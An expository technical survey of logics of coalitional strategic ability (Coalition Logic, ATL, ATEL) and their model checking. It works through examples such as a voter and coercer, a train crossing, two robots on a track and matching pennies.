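# What coalitions of agents can achieve or prevent when the goals concern knowledge: logics of strategic ability and their model checking

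## What is being asked, and the models used to ask it

Logics of strategic ability are formal languages for stating what a group of agents can bring about or prevent, whatever the remaining agents do. An agent is anything that acts, such as a person, a program or a robot. A coalition is any set of agents acting together, including a single agent, all the agents or the empty set. Computer scientists use these logics to describe systems with several independent parts, such as communication protocols, teams of robots and voting procedures, and to check by algorithm whether a system has the properties its designers want. A coalition's goal may concern the world, for instance that a safe is open. It may also concern what somebody knows, for instance that the auditor finds out who opened the safe, or that a burglar never learns the combination. Goals about knowledge are called epistemic goals.

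A voter and a coercer illustrate both sorts of goal. The voter takes part in a referendum on one proposal, and the coercer wants to dictate her vote. We can ask whether the voter can cast the vote she wants, whether the coercer can learn how she voted, and whether she can stop him from learning it. The answer to both of the last two questions can be no, because a coercer with no sure way of learning the vote may still learn it by luck, in which case the voter had no sure way of stopping him.

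*Playing to Learn, or to Keep Secret* (Tabatabaei and Jamroga, 2023) models a minimal voting scenario with a voter and a coercer. The voter can vote for proposal A, vote against it or do nothing, while the coercer can only do nothing.

```
         votes for A
   s0 -----------------> s1   Voted, V_A
    |                     :
    |                     :   the coercer cannot
    |                     :   tell s1 from s2
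    |   votes against A   :
    +------------------> s2   Voted
```

Here the voter can vote either way. The coercer sees that she has voted but not how, so her vote stays secret whatever she does. This result depends entirely on the dotted line, which the modellers put there. In *Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information*, Jamroga, Knapik and Kurpiewski (2016) add two moves. After voting, the voter can give the coercer proof of her vote, such as a receipt or a phone picture of the ballot, or she can refuse. He then punishes her or lets her go. She can still keep her vote secret by refusing, but the coercer can now punish her unless she proves that she obeyed. This ensures that she either votes as he demands or is punished, though he cannot force her to give him proof.

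### Games played in steps

Answering such questions by calculation requires an exact model, usually a concurrent game structure. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) introduced this model for systems whose behaviour depends on several independent decision-makers. It consists of a finite set of agents, a finite set of states, a list of the basic facts true in each state, at least one available action for every agent in every state, and a transition rule. For each state and each joint action (one action per agent), the rule gives exactly one next state. All agents choose at the same moment, without seeing what the others do. When agents take turns, as in chess, the modeller gives everyone except the player whose turn it is a single action, "pass".

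*Logical Methods for Specification and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems* (Jamroga, 2015) uses a structure with two agents and three states. The agents are equally strong robots on opposite sides of a carriage, which sits on a circular track with positions 0, 1 and 2. Each robot can push or wait. Robot 1 pushes clockwise and robot 2 anticlockwise, so if both push, the carriage stays where it is. The states are q0, q1 and q2, and the basic facts pos0, pos1 and pos2 give the carriage's position.

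| Current state | Both wait | Both push | Only robot 1 pushes | Only robot 2 pushes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q0 | q0 | q0 | q1 | q2 |
| q1 | q1 | q1 | q2 | q0 |
| q2 | q2 | q2 | q0 | q1 |

The table has twelve entries, one for each transition, and the size of a structure is usually measured by its number of transitions. This number grows quickly with the number of agents. For example, ten robots with two actions each would need 1,024 columns.

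Each row is a small one-shot game whose outcomes are again rows of the table. Bulling, Goranko and Jamroga (2015), in *Logics for Reasoning About Strategic Abilities in Multi-player Games*, point out that this generalises the older models of the repeated game, in which the players meet the same situation every round, and the game tree, in which play never returns to an earlier position. The structure contains no payoffs and no assumption that anyone is rational. A coalition counts as able to achieve a goal only if it can secure it against everything the others might do, a criterion Jamroga describes as very weak by the standards of game theory. Planning for the worst case is sensible for a voter facing a coercer, but it can understate what agents whose interests partly agree would achieve.

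### Paths and time

A path is an infinite sequence of states in which some joint action leads from each state to the next. Write λ for a path and λ[0], λ[1], λ[2] and so on for its successive states. Temporal operators turn a statement about states into a statement about paths:

- X φ ("next") is true on λ if φ is true at λ[1].
- F φ ("eventually") is true on λ if φ is true at λ[i] for some i ≥ 0, so now or at some later step.
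- G φ ("always") is true on λ if φ is true at λ[i] for every i ≥ 0.
- φ U ψ ("until") is true on λ if ψ is true at some λ[i] and φ is true at every λ[j] with j < i.

Suppose the carriage starts at q0, robot 1 always pushes and robot 2 always waits. The path is then q0, q1, q2, repeating forever. On this path X pos1 and F pos2 are true, G pos0 is false, and (¬pos2) U pos2 is true, where ¬ means "not". Operators can also be nested. For example, G F pos2 means that at every point on the path the carriage is at position 2 or will be there later, so it keeps coming back. In the referendum, casting a vote is an F goal, and keeping it secret is a G goal because secrecy has to hold at every step.

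If both robots wait forever, the carriage never leaves q0 and F pos2 is false. Whether the carriage reaches position 2 from q0 therefore depends on what the robots do. With the strategic operator ⟨⟨A⟩⟩, the formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F pos2 means that coalition A has a joint strategy under which F pos2 holds on every path consistent with that strategy.

### What an agent knows

Nothing so far limits what the agents see. To do this, the modeller gives each agent a an indistinguishability relation ∼a, which links two states whenever they look the same to a. This is an equivalence relation, so it sorts the states into separate groups, and the agent can tell only which group it is in. Agent a knows φ in state q, written K_a φ, exactly when φ is true in every state that looks like q to a. In the referendum the coercer's groups are {s0} and {s1, s2}. At s1 he knows Voted, which is true in both s1 and s2. He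 knows neither V_A nor its negation, because V_A is true in s1 and false in s2.

On this definition, whatever an agent knows is true, and an agent who does not know something knows that it does not know it. An agent also knows every logical consequence of what it knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) calls this the problem of logical omniscience, since no human reasons this well. The idealisation is conservative when the goal is secrecy, because if a perfect reasoner in the coercer's place could not work out the vote, a real coercer with the same information could not either. But when the goal is for an agent to learn something, a model may count the agent as knowing what a person would never manage to work out from the evidence.

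The modeller must also decide how much agents remember. If indistinguishability is a relation between states, an agent remembers only what the current state records. Under perfect recall, the relation is between whole histories, and two histories look the same to an agent only if it observed the same things throughout both.

### What a group knows

The carriage example shows the difference between several senses in which a group can know something. Jamroga lets each robot sense only the floor beneath it. Robot 1 senses colour, which is the same at positions 0 and 2. Robot 2 senses texture, which is the same at positions 0 and 1. So q0 ∼₁ q2 and q0 ∼₂ q1, and no other different states are linked.

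Mutual knowledge, E φ, means that every member of the group knows φ. Distributed knowledge, D φ, means that the members would know φ if they pooled their information. Two states then look the same to the group only if no member can tell them apart, because a member who could would be able to inform the rest. Common knowledge, C φ, means that everyone knows φ, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. It holds in the actual state if φ is true in every state that can be reached from there in any number of steps, each along some member's link.

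| Fact and actual state | Robot 1 knows it | Robot 2 knows it | D | E | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pos0, at q0 | no | no | yes | no | no |
| pos2, at q2 | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| ¬pos1, at q2 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| pos0 or pos1 or pos2, at any state | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

At q0 neither robot alone can locate the carriage, but together they can, because colour rules out position 1 and texture rules out position 2. At q2 both robots know that the carriage is not at position 1, since robot 2 recognises q2 and robot 1 considers only q2 and q0 possible. But at q0 robot 2 could not tell position 0 from position 1, so robot 1 does not know that robot 2 knows. Common knowledge of ¬pos1 fails at q2 because the chain of links runs from q2 to q0 to q1, where ¬pos1 is false.

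The difference between mutual and common knowledge can decide what a group is able to do. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) shows this with the muddy children puzzle. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each sees only the other's. Both know that at least one child is muddy, but Alice does not know that Bob knows it, because as far as she knows, she might be clean. Their father repeatedly asks whether either child can prove that he or she is muddy. Without further information, they always answer "no". If he first announces to both of them together that at least one child is muddy, they answer "no" once and then "yes", because Bob's first "no" shows Alice that he sees mud on her. Each already knew what he announced, so telling them separately would not have helped.

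Common knowledge can also be impossible to achieve. Halpern and Moses consider two army divisions that must attack together and can communicate only through messengers who may get lost. They prove that no exchange of messages produces common knowledge of the plan when delivery is not guaranteed.

### Checking a statement by machine

Model checking determines by algorithm whether a formula is true at a given state of a finite model. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009), in *Model Checking*, contrast it with the older practice of proving programs correct by hand, which worked for small programs but not for large ones. A model checker searches the model exhaustively, and when a property fails, most tools produce an execution that shows the failure.

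To check a knowledge formula, the algorithm works from the inside out, collecting the states where each part is true. For example, K₁¬pos2 means "robot 1 knows that the carriage is not at position 2". The part pos2 is true in {q2}, so ¬pos2 is true in {q0, q1}. K₁¬pos2 is true in a state exactly when every state that robot 1 cannot distinguish from it is in {q0, q1}. State q0 is excluded because robot 1 cannot distinguish it from q2, so the answer is {q1}. According to Jamroga, the running time is proportional to the size of the model times the length of the formula. A positive answer applies to the model checked, and it holds for a real system such as a polling station only as far as the model's states, actions and indistinguishability links match what happens there.

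Adding strategies makes the task harder, and complexity classes measure how much harder. P consists of the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in a number of steps polynomial in the length of the input. NP consists of those for which a polynomial-time algorithm can confirm every "yes" answer given the right evidence, such as a completed puzzle. Δ₂ᵖ consists of those that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve with an NP oracle, a hypothetical subroutine that answers any NP question in one step. PSPACE consists of those that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. Each of these four classes contains the ones before it, and nobody has proved that any two of them differ. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly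 on every input. Deciding whether an arbitrary program ever halts is the classic example.

These measures describe the worst case relative to the length of the input, so it matters how the model is written. An explicit model lists every state and transition. A succinct model is a short program or a set of Boolean formulas that generates them. If each of twenty voters has voted for, voted against or not yet voted, there are about 3.5 billion combinations, but a few lines of code can describe them all. An algorithm that is fast relative to the explicit list may be impractically slow relative to those few lines. *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems* (He, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2026) studies the succinct case because it is closer to the input of practical tools such as MCMAS, a model checker for multi-agent systems.

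### Where the logics came from

Amir Pnueli brought the temporal operators into computer science in 1977, when he proposed temporal logic for programs that run indefinitely and so have no final result to check. In the early 1980s, Clarke and Emerson in the United States, and independently Queille and Sifakis in France, developed this idea into model checking. Philosophers began the logic of knowledge, with work by G. H. von Wright in 1951 and Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* in 1962. David Lewis argued in 1969 that conventions such as stopping at a red light rest on common knowledge, which the economist Robert Aumann defined mathematically in 1976. The concepts of strategy and coalition come from game theory.

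Alur and colleagues combined temporal logic with games. Earlier temporal logics could state that something happens on every path or on at least one, which suits a closed system, where nothing outside interferes. Alur and colleagues wanted to ask whether a component that has to work among others can choose its actions so that a property holds whatever the others do. A first version of their logic, ATL, appeared in 1997, and operators for knowledge were added a few years later.

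## What a coalition can achieve

The simplest claims about ability concern a single step. Pauly (1999), in *Modeling Coalitional Power in Modal Logic*, introduced Coalition Logic to express them. He took the idea from social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, where a group is effective for a set of outcomes if it can guarantee that the outcome lies in that set. His formula [C]φ means that coalition C is effective for φ at the next state. In the notation used so far this is ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X φ, and its truth clause is:

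- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X φ is true at state q if and only if **there is** a joint action of A such that, **for every** joint action of the agents outside A, φ is true at the resulting state.

When the carriage is at position 0 and robot 1 pushes, the carriage ends up at position 0 or 1, depending on robot 2. If robot 1 waits, it ends up at position 0 or 2. So robot 1 can keep the carriage out of position 2 after the next step by pushing, or out of position 1 by waiting, but it cannot ensure any particular position. The two robots together can ensure any of the three.

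The order of the quantifiers requires the coalition to have one joint action that works against everything the others might do, without first seeing what they do. Alur and colleagues illustrate this with two processes, a and b, which each control one bit. Both bits start at 0, and in the next step each process can leave its bit alone or set it to 1. Process b's goal is for the bits to be equal. If b leaves its bit at 0, a may set its own to 1, and if b sets its bit to 1, a may leave its own at 0. So b cannot ensure equality, even though it has a good reply to each of a's actions. If the modeller gives b an extra action that sets b's bit to 1 exactly when a sets its own to 1 in the same step, b can ensure equality by choosing that action, although the truth clause is unchanged.

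Coalition Logic and ATL fix this order of quantifiers, with "there is" before "for all". *First-Order Coalition Logic* (Catta, Galimullin and Murano, 2025) studies a language with explicit quantifiers over actions, which can come in any order. One formula describes a security game in which the attacker sees the defender's action before choosing its own. It is true when, for every action of the defender, there is an action of the attacker that wins for all actions of the environment. No single coalition operator has this order of quantifiers.

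### Pauly's laws

Some statements about ability are true in every concurrent game structure, and Pauly gave axioms for them in *A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games* (2002). Goranko, Jamroga and Turrini match each axiom to a property of games in *Strategic Games and Truly Playable Effectivity Functions*. Here N is the set of all agents, ⊤ is a statement that is always true, and ⊥ is one that is never true.

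- **Safety:** ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X ⊤. Every coalition has at least one joint action, and ⊤ is true wherever that action leads.
- **Liveness:** ¬⟨⟨A⟩⟩X ⊥. Every joint action leads to some next state, and ⊥ is false there.
- **Monotonicity:** if φ implies ψ in every model, then ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X φ implies ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X ψ. The joint action that guarantees φ also guarantees ψ.
- **Superadditivity:** if A and B have no members in common, then ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X φ and ⟨⟨B⟩⟩X ψ together imply ⟨⟨A∪B⟩⟩X (φ ∧ ψ). A's action guarantees φ whatever everyone else does, including B. B's action guarantees ψ whatever A does. If both coalitions act, both guarantees hold.
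- **Maximality for N:** ¬⟨⟨∅⟩⟩X ¬φ implies ⟨⟨N⟩⟩X φ. The empty coalition has nothing to choose, so it "ensures" ¬φ only if every possible next state satisfies ¬φ. If that is not so, some joint action of all the agents leads to φ, and together they can perform it.

The carriage illustrates superadditivity. At q0, robot 1 can rule out position 2 by pushing, and robot 2 can rule out position 1 by pushing, so if both push, the carriage stays at position 0. Superadditivity requires that the coalitions share no members. Robot 1 alone can rule out position 2 by pushing and position 1 by waiting, but it cannot push and wait at once, so it cannot keep the carriage at position 0.

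For the same reason, a familiar law of modal logic fails here, as Wang (2026) points out in *A Logic of Inability*. If A can ensure φ, and A can ensure that φ implies ψ, it does not follow that A can ensure ψ, because A may need a different action for each guarantee. In the carriage example, let φ be "not at position 1" and ψ be "at position 0". Robot 1 can ensure φ by waiting and "φ implies ψ" by pushing, but it cannot ensure ψ.

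Safety and superadditivity together imply that a coalition keeps all its abilities when it gains members. By safety, the newcomers can ensure ⊤, so if A can ensure φ, then by superadditivity the enlarged coalition can ensure φ ∧ ⊤, which is equivalent to φ. In the logic, the coalition chooses its new members' actions and can always choose ones that do no harm, whereas a real team can get worse when someone joins.

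Li and Ju (2024), in *A minimal coalition logic*, argue that the models behind these laws assume too much: that every coalition always has an available joint action, that available actions of separate coalitions can always be combined, and that a joint action of all the agents has exactly one outcome. In one of their examples, Adam and Bob are trapped in a laboratory with a leaking container of toxic gas and two gas masks. Each can save himself whatever the other does, so by superadditivity they can both survive. With only one mask, each could put it on if the other left it alone, but they could not both wear it, and superadditivity would fail. Maximality for N relies on the third assumption. It fails if a coin toss decides the next state, because heads is possible but all the agents together cannot ensure it. Chen and Ju (2025), in *Seven kinds of equivalent models for generalized coalition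 logics*, work with the eight logics that result from keeping or dropping each assumption. A modeller can often restore the standard laws by adding detail, such as a rule for who gets the mask when both reach for it, or an extra agent who decides how the coin lands.

Pauly proved that his axioms are complete, meaning that every formula of Coalition Logic that is true in all models follows from them. He also claimed that any assignment of powers to coalitions that satisfies the five properties comes from some game. Goranko and colleagues found that this is wrong when there are infinitely many outcomes. In their counterexample, the outcomes are the natural numbers and a single player can force exactly the infinite sets. The five properties hold, but no game gives a player these powers, because a lone player's strategy determines a single outcome, so the player can force a set with one element.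 They also showed that the axioms remain complete after the correction.

### Ability over time

Goals such as "the carriage eventually reaches position 2" need more than one step, and therefore strategies. In ATL, a strategy for agent a is a function that takes any finite sequence of states (the history so far) and returns an action available to a in the last of them. Let F_A be a set of strategies, one for each member of A. Write out(q, F_A) for the set of all paths that start at q and can occur when the members of A follow F_A and the other agents do anything they like. The truth clauses are:

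- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X φ is true at q iff there is an F_A such that, for every path λ in out(q, F_A), φ is true at λ[1].
- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩G φ is true at q iff there is an F_A such that, for every λ in out(q, F_A) and every i ≥ 0, φ is true at λ[i].
- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ U ψ is true at q iff there is an F_A such that, for every λ in out(q, F_A), there is an i ≥ 0 with ψ true at λ[i] and φ true at λ[j] for every j < i.

⟨⟨A⟩⟩F φ abbreviates ⟨⟨A⟩⟩⊤ U φ. As before, one set of strategies must work for all outcomes. In the clause for U, the number i can depend on the path, so the coalition may reach its goal sooner on some paths than on others. In the clause for X, only the first action matters, so the clause reduces to Pauly's. ATL is therefore Coalition Logic with G and U added, and Catta and colleagues note that it is strictly more expressive.

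With the empty coalition or the coalition of all agents, ATL expresses what older temporal logics already could. The empty coalition has no strategies to choose, so ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G φ means that φ always holds on every path. All the agents together determine the path completely, so ⟨⟨N⟩⟩F φ means that φ eventually holds on at least one path. With other coalitions, ATL can express properties that those logics cannot. Alur and colleagues give the example of a multiprocessor's memory, where no processor should ever be permanently blocked from reading a cell. An older temporal logic can state that it is always possible for the processor to read eventually, but this may depend on the other processors' cooperation. The ATL formula ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G⟨⟨a⟩⟩F read states that processor a can always ensure that it eventually reads, whatever the others do.

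### The algorithm, worked by hand

Alur and colleagues model a train and a gate controller at a railway crossing. The model has four states, and in each state only one agent has a choice.

| State | Where the train is | Who chooses | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| t0 | outside | train | t0 (stay), t1 (request entry) |
| t1 | outside, has requested entry | controller | t2 (grant), t0 (deny), t1 (delay) |
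| t2 | outside, has permission | train | t3 (enter), t0 (give up permission) |
| t3 | in the gate | controller | t3 (keep the gate closed), t0 (reopen it) |

The algorithm uses one basic operation, the pre-image. Pre(A, Z) is the set of states from which A has a joint action that leads into the set Z whatever the other agents do. In this model, a state belongs to Pre(A, Z) if the agent who chooses there is in A and at least one next state is in Z, or if that agent is not in A and every next state is in Z.

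The formula ⟨⟨controller⟩⟩G out means that the controller can keep the train out forever. To check it, the algorithm starts with the set of states where "out" is true, {t0, t1, t2}, and repeatedly removes the states from which the controller cannot keep the system inside the set.

1. Start with Z = {t0, t1, t2}.
2. Pre(controller, Z) = {t0, t1, t3}. State t2 is missing because the train can move from there to t3. State t3 is present because the controller can reopen the gate, but "out" is false there. Intersecting with {t0, t1, t2} gives Z = {t0, t1}.
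3. Pre(controller, {t0, t1}) is again {t0, t1, t3}, and the intersection is again {t0, t1}. Nothing changes, so the algorithm stops.

The controller can keep the train out from t0 and t1, but not once it has granted permission.

The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩out U in means that coalition A can ensure that the train gets in, with "out" true until then. To check it, the algorithm starts with the states where "in" is true and repeatedly adds states where "out" is true and from which A can force the next state to be in the set.

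| Round | Train alone | Train and controller together |
|---|---|---|
| Start | {t3} | {t3} |
| 1 | {t2, t3} | {t2, t3} |
| 2 | {t2, t3}, stop | {t1, t2, t3} |
| 3 | | {t0, t1, t2, t3} |
| 4 | | no change, stop |

The train can get in by itself only if it has permission. With the controller's help it can get in from anywhere.

Each loop solves an equation. The set Z of states where ⟨⟨A⟩⟩G φ is true satisfies "Z = the states in Pre(A, Z) where φ is true", because A can keep φ true forever exactly when φ is true now and A can force a move to a state from which it can keep φ true forever. The set for ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ U ψ satisfies "Z = the states where ψ is true, plus the states in Pre(A, Z) where φ is true". These equations can have several solutions, called fixpoints, and the correct one is the greatest for G and the least for U. The empty set also solves the controller's equation for G, but it leaves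 out t0 and t1, where the controller can succeed. The set of all four states also solves the U equation for the train alone, but it wrongly includes t0. From there the train can move to t1, but the controller can send it back to t0 every time, so the train never enters the gate.

The algorithm also yields a strategy. For G, each remaining state has a joint action that keeps play in the set. For U, each added state has a joint action that leads to a state added in an earlier round. The same action works every time play returns to that state, so the coalition does not need to remember the history. In ATL, perfect recall therefore does not change what a coalition can achieve.

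Each round but the last adds or removes at least one state, so the number of rounds is at most one more than the number of states. Alur and colleagues avoid repeating the pre-image step from scratch by splitting each step of the game in two. The coalition first chooses its joint action, which leads to an intermediate state, and the other agents then choose theirs. Known methods solve these turn-based games in time proportional to their size, so checking a formula of length ℓ in a structure with m transitions takes time proportional to m × ℓ. The problem is P-complete, even for a single fixed formula.

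### Goals about knowledge

ATL cannot express that somebody finds something out. *Tractable Multiagent Planning for Epistemic Goals* (van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2002) adds this in ATEL, alternating-time temporal epistemic logic. Its models are game structures with an indistinguishability relation for every agent. The language adds the operators K_a for the knowledge of agent a, and E_B and C_B for mutual and common knowledge in a group B, with the truth conditions already given. Knowledge can appear inside the coalition operator, as in ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F K_a φ, "A can bring it about that a knows φ". It can also appear outside, as in one of the paper's examples, where if Bob knows the combination of a safe, he is able to open it for as long as the combination stays the same. Another example, for which the paper adds distributed knowledge, is D_A φ → ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F E_A φ, which means that whatever the members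 of A would know by pooling their information, they can make sure that each of them comes to know. Some systems lack this property, including the one with the two robots and the carriage. At q0, colour and texture together show that the carriage is at position 0, but the robots have no action for telling each other anything, and there is no state in which both know pos0.

Van der Hoek and Wooldridge's main application is planning. Giunchiglia and colleagues had already treated planning as model checking, by describing the domain as a model and checking whether some path leads to the goal. Van der Hoek and Wooldridge extend this to groups and to goals about knowledge. To find out whether coalition A has a plan for informing agent a of φ, one checks whether ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F K_a φ is true at the initial state. If it is, the strategies that make it true are the plan.

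The knowledge operators add little computation. The algorithm works from the inside out, so it has already replaced K_a φ with a set of states by the time it reaches ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F. To check ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩F K₂pos2 for the carriage, it finds that K₂pos2 is true only in q2 and then checks whether the robots can reach q2, as it would for any other goal in ATL. Model checking ATEL is complete for P. It is at least as hard as model checking ATL, because ATEL contains ATL. It is also in P, because the fixpoint loops and the knowledge operators all take polynomial time. K and E require checking only each state's links. Common knowledge takes the longest of the three, because it requires finding all chains of links, which takes time proportional to the cube of the number of states. The algorithm does this at most once for each part of the formula.

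ATEL separates knowledge from strategy, which keeps model checking computationally easy. But a strategy may then depend on facts the agent cannot see, so the agent may be unable to carry it out. Model checking is harder if agents must be able to follow their strategies.

### Two trains and a tunnel

Van der Hoek and Wooldridge tried the method on a system that Alur and colleagues had modelled in MOCHA, a model checker for ATL. An eastbound and a westbound train run on separate circular tracks, which both pass through a tunnel with room for only one train. Each train is away, waiting or in the tunnel, and may stay in its current state for any length of time. It signals to a controller when it arrives at the tunnel and when it leaves. Each train has its own traffic light, and both lights start red. When a train arrives, the controller turns that train's light green if the other light is red,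 and turns the green light red again when the train has left.

MOCHA had no knowledge operators, so knowledge was translated into ATL. Two states count as indistinguishable to agent a if a's local state, meaning its own variables and its place in its program, is the same in both. So a knows φ in local state s exactly when φ is true in every reachable state in which a's local state is s. In ATL this is ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G(state_a = s → φ), which MOCHA can check.

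The checks showed that a train in the tunnel knows that the other train is not there, but a train outside does not know whether the other is inside. The second result depends on what counts as the train's local state. The controller gives one train a green light only while the other's light is red, and a train's light turns red only after that train has left the tunnel. A waiting train whose local state included the colour of its own light would therefore know, when the light turned green, that the tunnel was empty.

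For goals about knowledge, van der Hoek and Wooldridge listed the local states s₁, …, sₙ of agent a and rewrote ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F K_a φ as a disjunction:

```
for some i from 1 to n:
     <<∅>>G (state_a = s_i  →  φ)     (s_i carries the information φ)
 and <<A>>F (state_a = s_i)           (A can bring a into s_i)
```

They used this to find that only all three agents together can always bring it about that the westbound train knows that the eastbound train is not in the tunnel. The westbound train has to be in the tunnel to know this, and no smaller coalition can guarantee getting it there. The westbound train can refuse to move, the eastbound train can stay in the tunnel forever, and the two trains cannot do it without the controller. Since the property holds in every reachable state, it is also common knowledge among the three agents that together they can achieve this. MOCHA reports whether a strategy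 exists but does not produce one.

The rewriting is sound in one direction. If the rewritten formula is true at the initial state, and knowledge concerns only reachable states, then A has a strategy that brings a into some s_i on every path, and φ is true in every reachable state where a is in s_i. So a knows φ when it gets there, and ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F K_a φ is true.

The other direction fails, because A may be able to force a into some informative local state without being able to choose which. Suppose Alice can ship a parcel to Bob or wait. When she ships it, the delivery firm notifies Bob by text or by email, as it prefers, and nothing changes after that. Bob has three local states: no message, text and email. If Alice ships the parcel, Bob will know that it has been shipped whichever way the firm tells him, so ⟨⟨Alice⟩⟩F K_Bob shipped is true. But every part of the disjunction is false:

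| Bob's local state | Does it carry "shipped"? | Can Alice force it? |
|---|---|---|
| no message | no | yes, he is in it now |
| text | yes | no, the firm may send an email |
| email | yes | no, the firm may send a text |

The error is again in the order of the quantifiers. The disjunction requires a single local state that works on all paths, while the original formula allows a different one on each path. The result for the trains is safe because the two formulas agree when only one local state carries the information, and for a train that state is being in the tunnel. In general, a correct translation first checks whether each local state of agent a carries φ, and then checks whether A can bring a into any of those that do. If a has n local states, this takes n checks of the first kind and one of the second, all of which MOCHA could perform.

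## What a coalition can prevent

ATL needs no new operator for prevention, because preventing a goal means achieving its negation. The controller at the railway crossing prevents the train from ever entering the gate by ensuring that the train stays out forever. In general, preventing an F goal means achieving a G goal, and preventing a G goal means achieving an F goal. But ordinary speech does not distinguish prevention from two other claims. Let A be a coalition, B the coalition of all the other agents, and γ a goal.

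- **A can prevent γ:** ⟨⟨A⟩⟩¬γ. A has a joint strategy under which γ is false on every path.
- **The others cannot achieve γ:** ¬⟨⟨B⟩⟩γ. Whatever joint strategy B follows, γ is false on at least one path that may result.
- **A cannot avoid γ:** ¬⟨⟨A⟩⟩¬γ. Whatever joint strategy A follows, γ is true on at least one path that may result.

The third claim is the negation of the first. Alur and colleagues have an abbreviation for it, written ⟦A⟧γ here, and call ⟦A⟧ the dual of ⟨⟨A⟩⟩. "Possible" is the dual of "necessary" in the same sense, since something is possible when its negation is not necessary.

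The first claim implies the second. Suppose A has a joint strategy under which γ is false on every path, and let B follow any joint strategy. Every agent is following a strategy, so exactly one path results. Because this path can occur under A's strategy, γ is false on it. The path can also occur under B's strategy, which therefore does not guarantee γ. Since B's strategy was arbitrary, B cannot achieve γ.

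*Beyond Ability* (Wang, 2026) derives this result for a single step from Pauly's laws. If A could ensure ¬φ and B could ensure φ, then by superadditivity all the agents together could ensure φ ∧ ¬φ, which liveness rules out.

### Matching pennies

The second claim does not imply the first. In matching pennies, two players each put down a coin at the same moment, heads or tails up. Player 1 wants the coins to match and player 2 wants them to differ. If they play forever, player 1 wants the coins to match in at least one round, and player 2 wants them never to match.

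Two states are enough to model this game. State m means that the coins matched in the last round, and state n means that they differed. The game starts in n. From either state, equal coins lead to m and different coins lead to n.

Player 1 cannot guarantee a match. Every strategy of player 1 allows a path on which the coins never match, because whichever side the strategy picks in each round, given the history, player 2 may put down the other. Player 2 cannot guarantee that the coins never match, because whichever side player 2's strategy picks in the first round, player 1 may put down the same one. So ⟨⟨1⟩⟩F match and ⟨⟨2⟩⟩G ¬match are both false at n.

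The fixpoint algorithm gives the same answer. Player 1 cannot force a move into m from any state, so the loop for F match stops at {m}. Player 2 cannot force a move into n from any state, so the loop for G ¬match starts with {n} and ends with the empty set.

The game at the crossing and the game of pennies together produce every combination of the three claims that can occur.

| Situation | A can prevent γ | The others cannot achieve γ | A cannot avoid γ |
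|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing at t0, where A is the controller and γ is "the train eventually enters" | true | true | false |
| Crossing at t2, with the same A and γ | false | false | true |
| Pennies at n, where A is player 2 and γ is "the coins eventually match" | false | true | true |

### Testing a common reading of the dual

Van der Hoek and Wooldridge define the dual for ATEL in the same way and explain it as what a group cannot avoid. They add that "the remaining agents in the system have a collection of strategies" that will bring the goal about. The formal definition is sound, but matching pennies is a counterexample to this added claim. Player 2 cannot avoid an eventual match, so ⟦2⟧F match is true at n, but player 1, the only remaining agent, has no strategy that guarantees a match.

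Alur and colleagues make the same slip in the introduction to their article, where they treat ⟦a⟧G φ as shorthand for saying that the agents other than a can ensure G φ. They later define it using negation, then use a one-round version of matching pennies to show that the two readings are not equivalent.

If A cannot avoid γ, then for each strategy of A the remaining agents have a reply that makes γ true. They may not have a single reply that works against every strategy, in which case they would have to know A's strategy to choose the right one. Bulling and colleagues make the same distinction for one-round games. A coalition is α-effective for a set of outcomes if it has one joint action that guarantees an outcome in the set. It is β-effective if, for every joint action of the others, it has some joint action that leads to an outcome in the set. In matching pennies, each player is β-effective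 but not α-effective for winning.

The word "prevent" is ambiguous. Bulling and colleagues describe β-effectivity as the ability to prevent undesired outcomes, but a few pages later they write "player 2 cannot prevent" for ¬⟨⟨2⟩⟩X ¬win, where preventing requires a single action that works against everything player 1 might do. From here on, "can prevent" has this second, stronger meaning.

Van der Hoek and Wooldridge use the dual to state that the environment cannot prevent a sender from sending a message until the receiver knows it. They assume that the environment does not discard messages forever, so a sender who keeps trying will succeed. Without that assumption, the formula does not guarantee delivery. Suppose that in every round the sender picks one of two channels while the environment jams one of them. The formula is true because the environment cannot be sure of blocking the message,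 but the message may still never get through. A designer who needs reliable delivery should instead ask whether the sender and the receiver can ensure it.

### When the gap closes

In a turn-based game, where only one agent has a choice in each state, either A can achieve γ or the other agents can prevent it. Game theorists call this property determinacy. For goals of the form F φ, the algorithm for ATL yields a short proof of determinacy.

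1. Let W be the set of states from which A can ensure F φ, and take any state q outside W. Then φ is false at q, since otherwise q would be in W.
2. A cannot force the next state into W from q, since otherwise the algorithm would have added q to W.
3. If a member of A chooses at q, then every possible next state is outside W. If one of the other agents chooses at q, then at least one next state is outside W, and that agent can pick it.
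4. In both cases the others can make sure that the next state is outside W too. By repeating this at every step they keep the game outside W forever, so φ is never true.

The crossing is turn-based, and the two calculations in the previous section agree with the proof. The train can get in by itself from t2 and t3, and the controller can keep it out from t0 and t1, so in every state exactly one of them can succeed. The stronger reading of the dual is therefore correct at the crossing. Alur and colleagues note that determinacy also holds in turn-based games for the more complex goals of ATL*, and in games where a scheduler picks who moves next.

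Step 3 fails for matching pennies. Player 1 cannot force the game from n into m, and player 2 cannot keep it out of m, because the next state depends on both coins.

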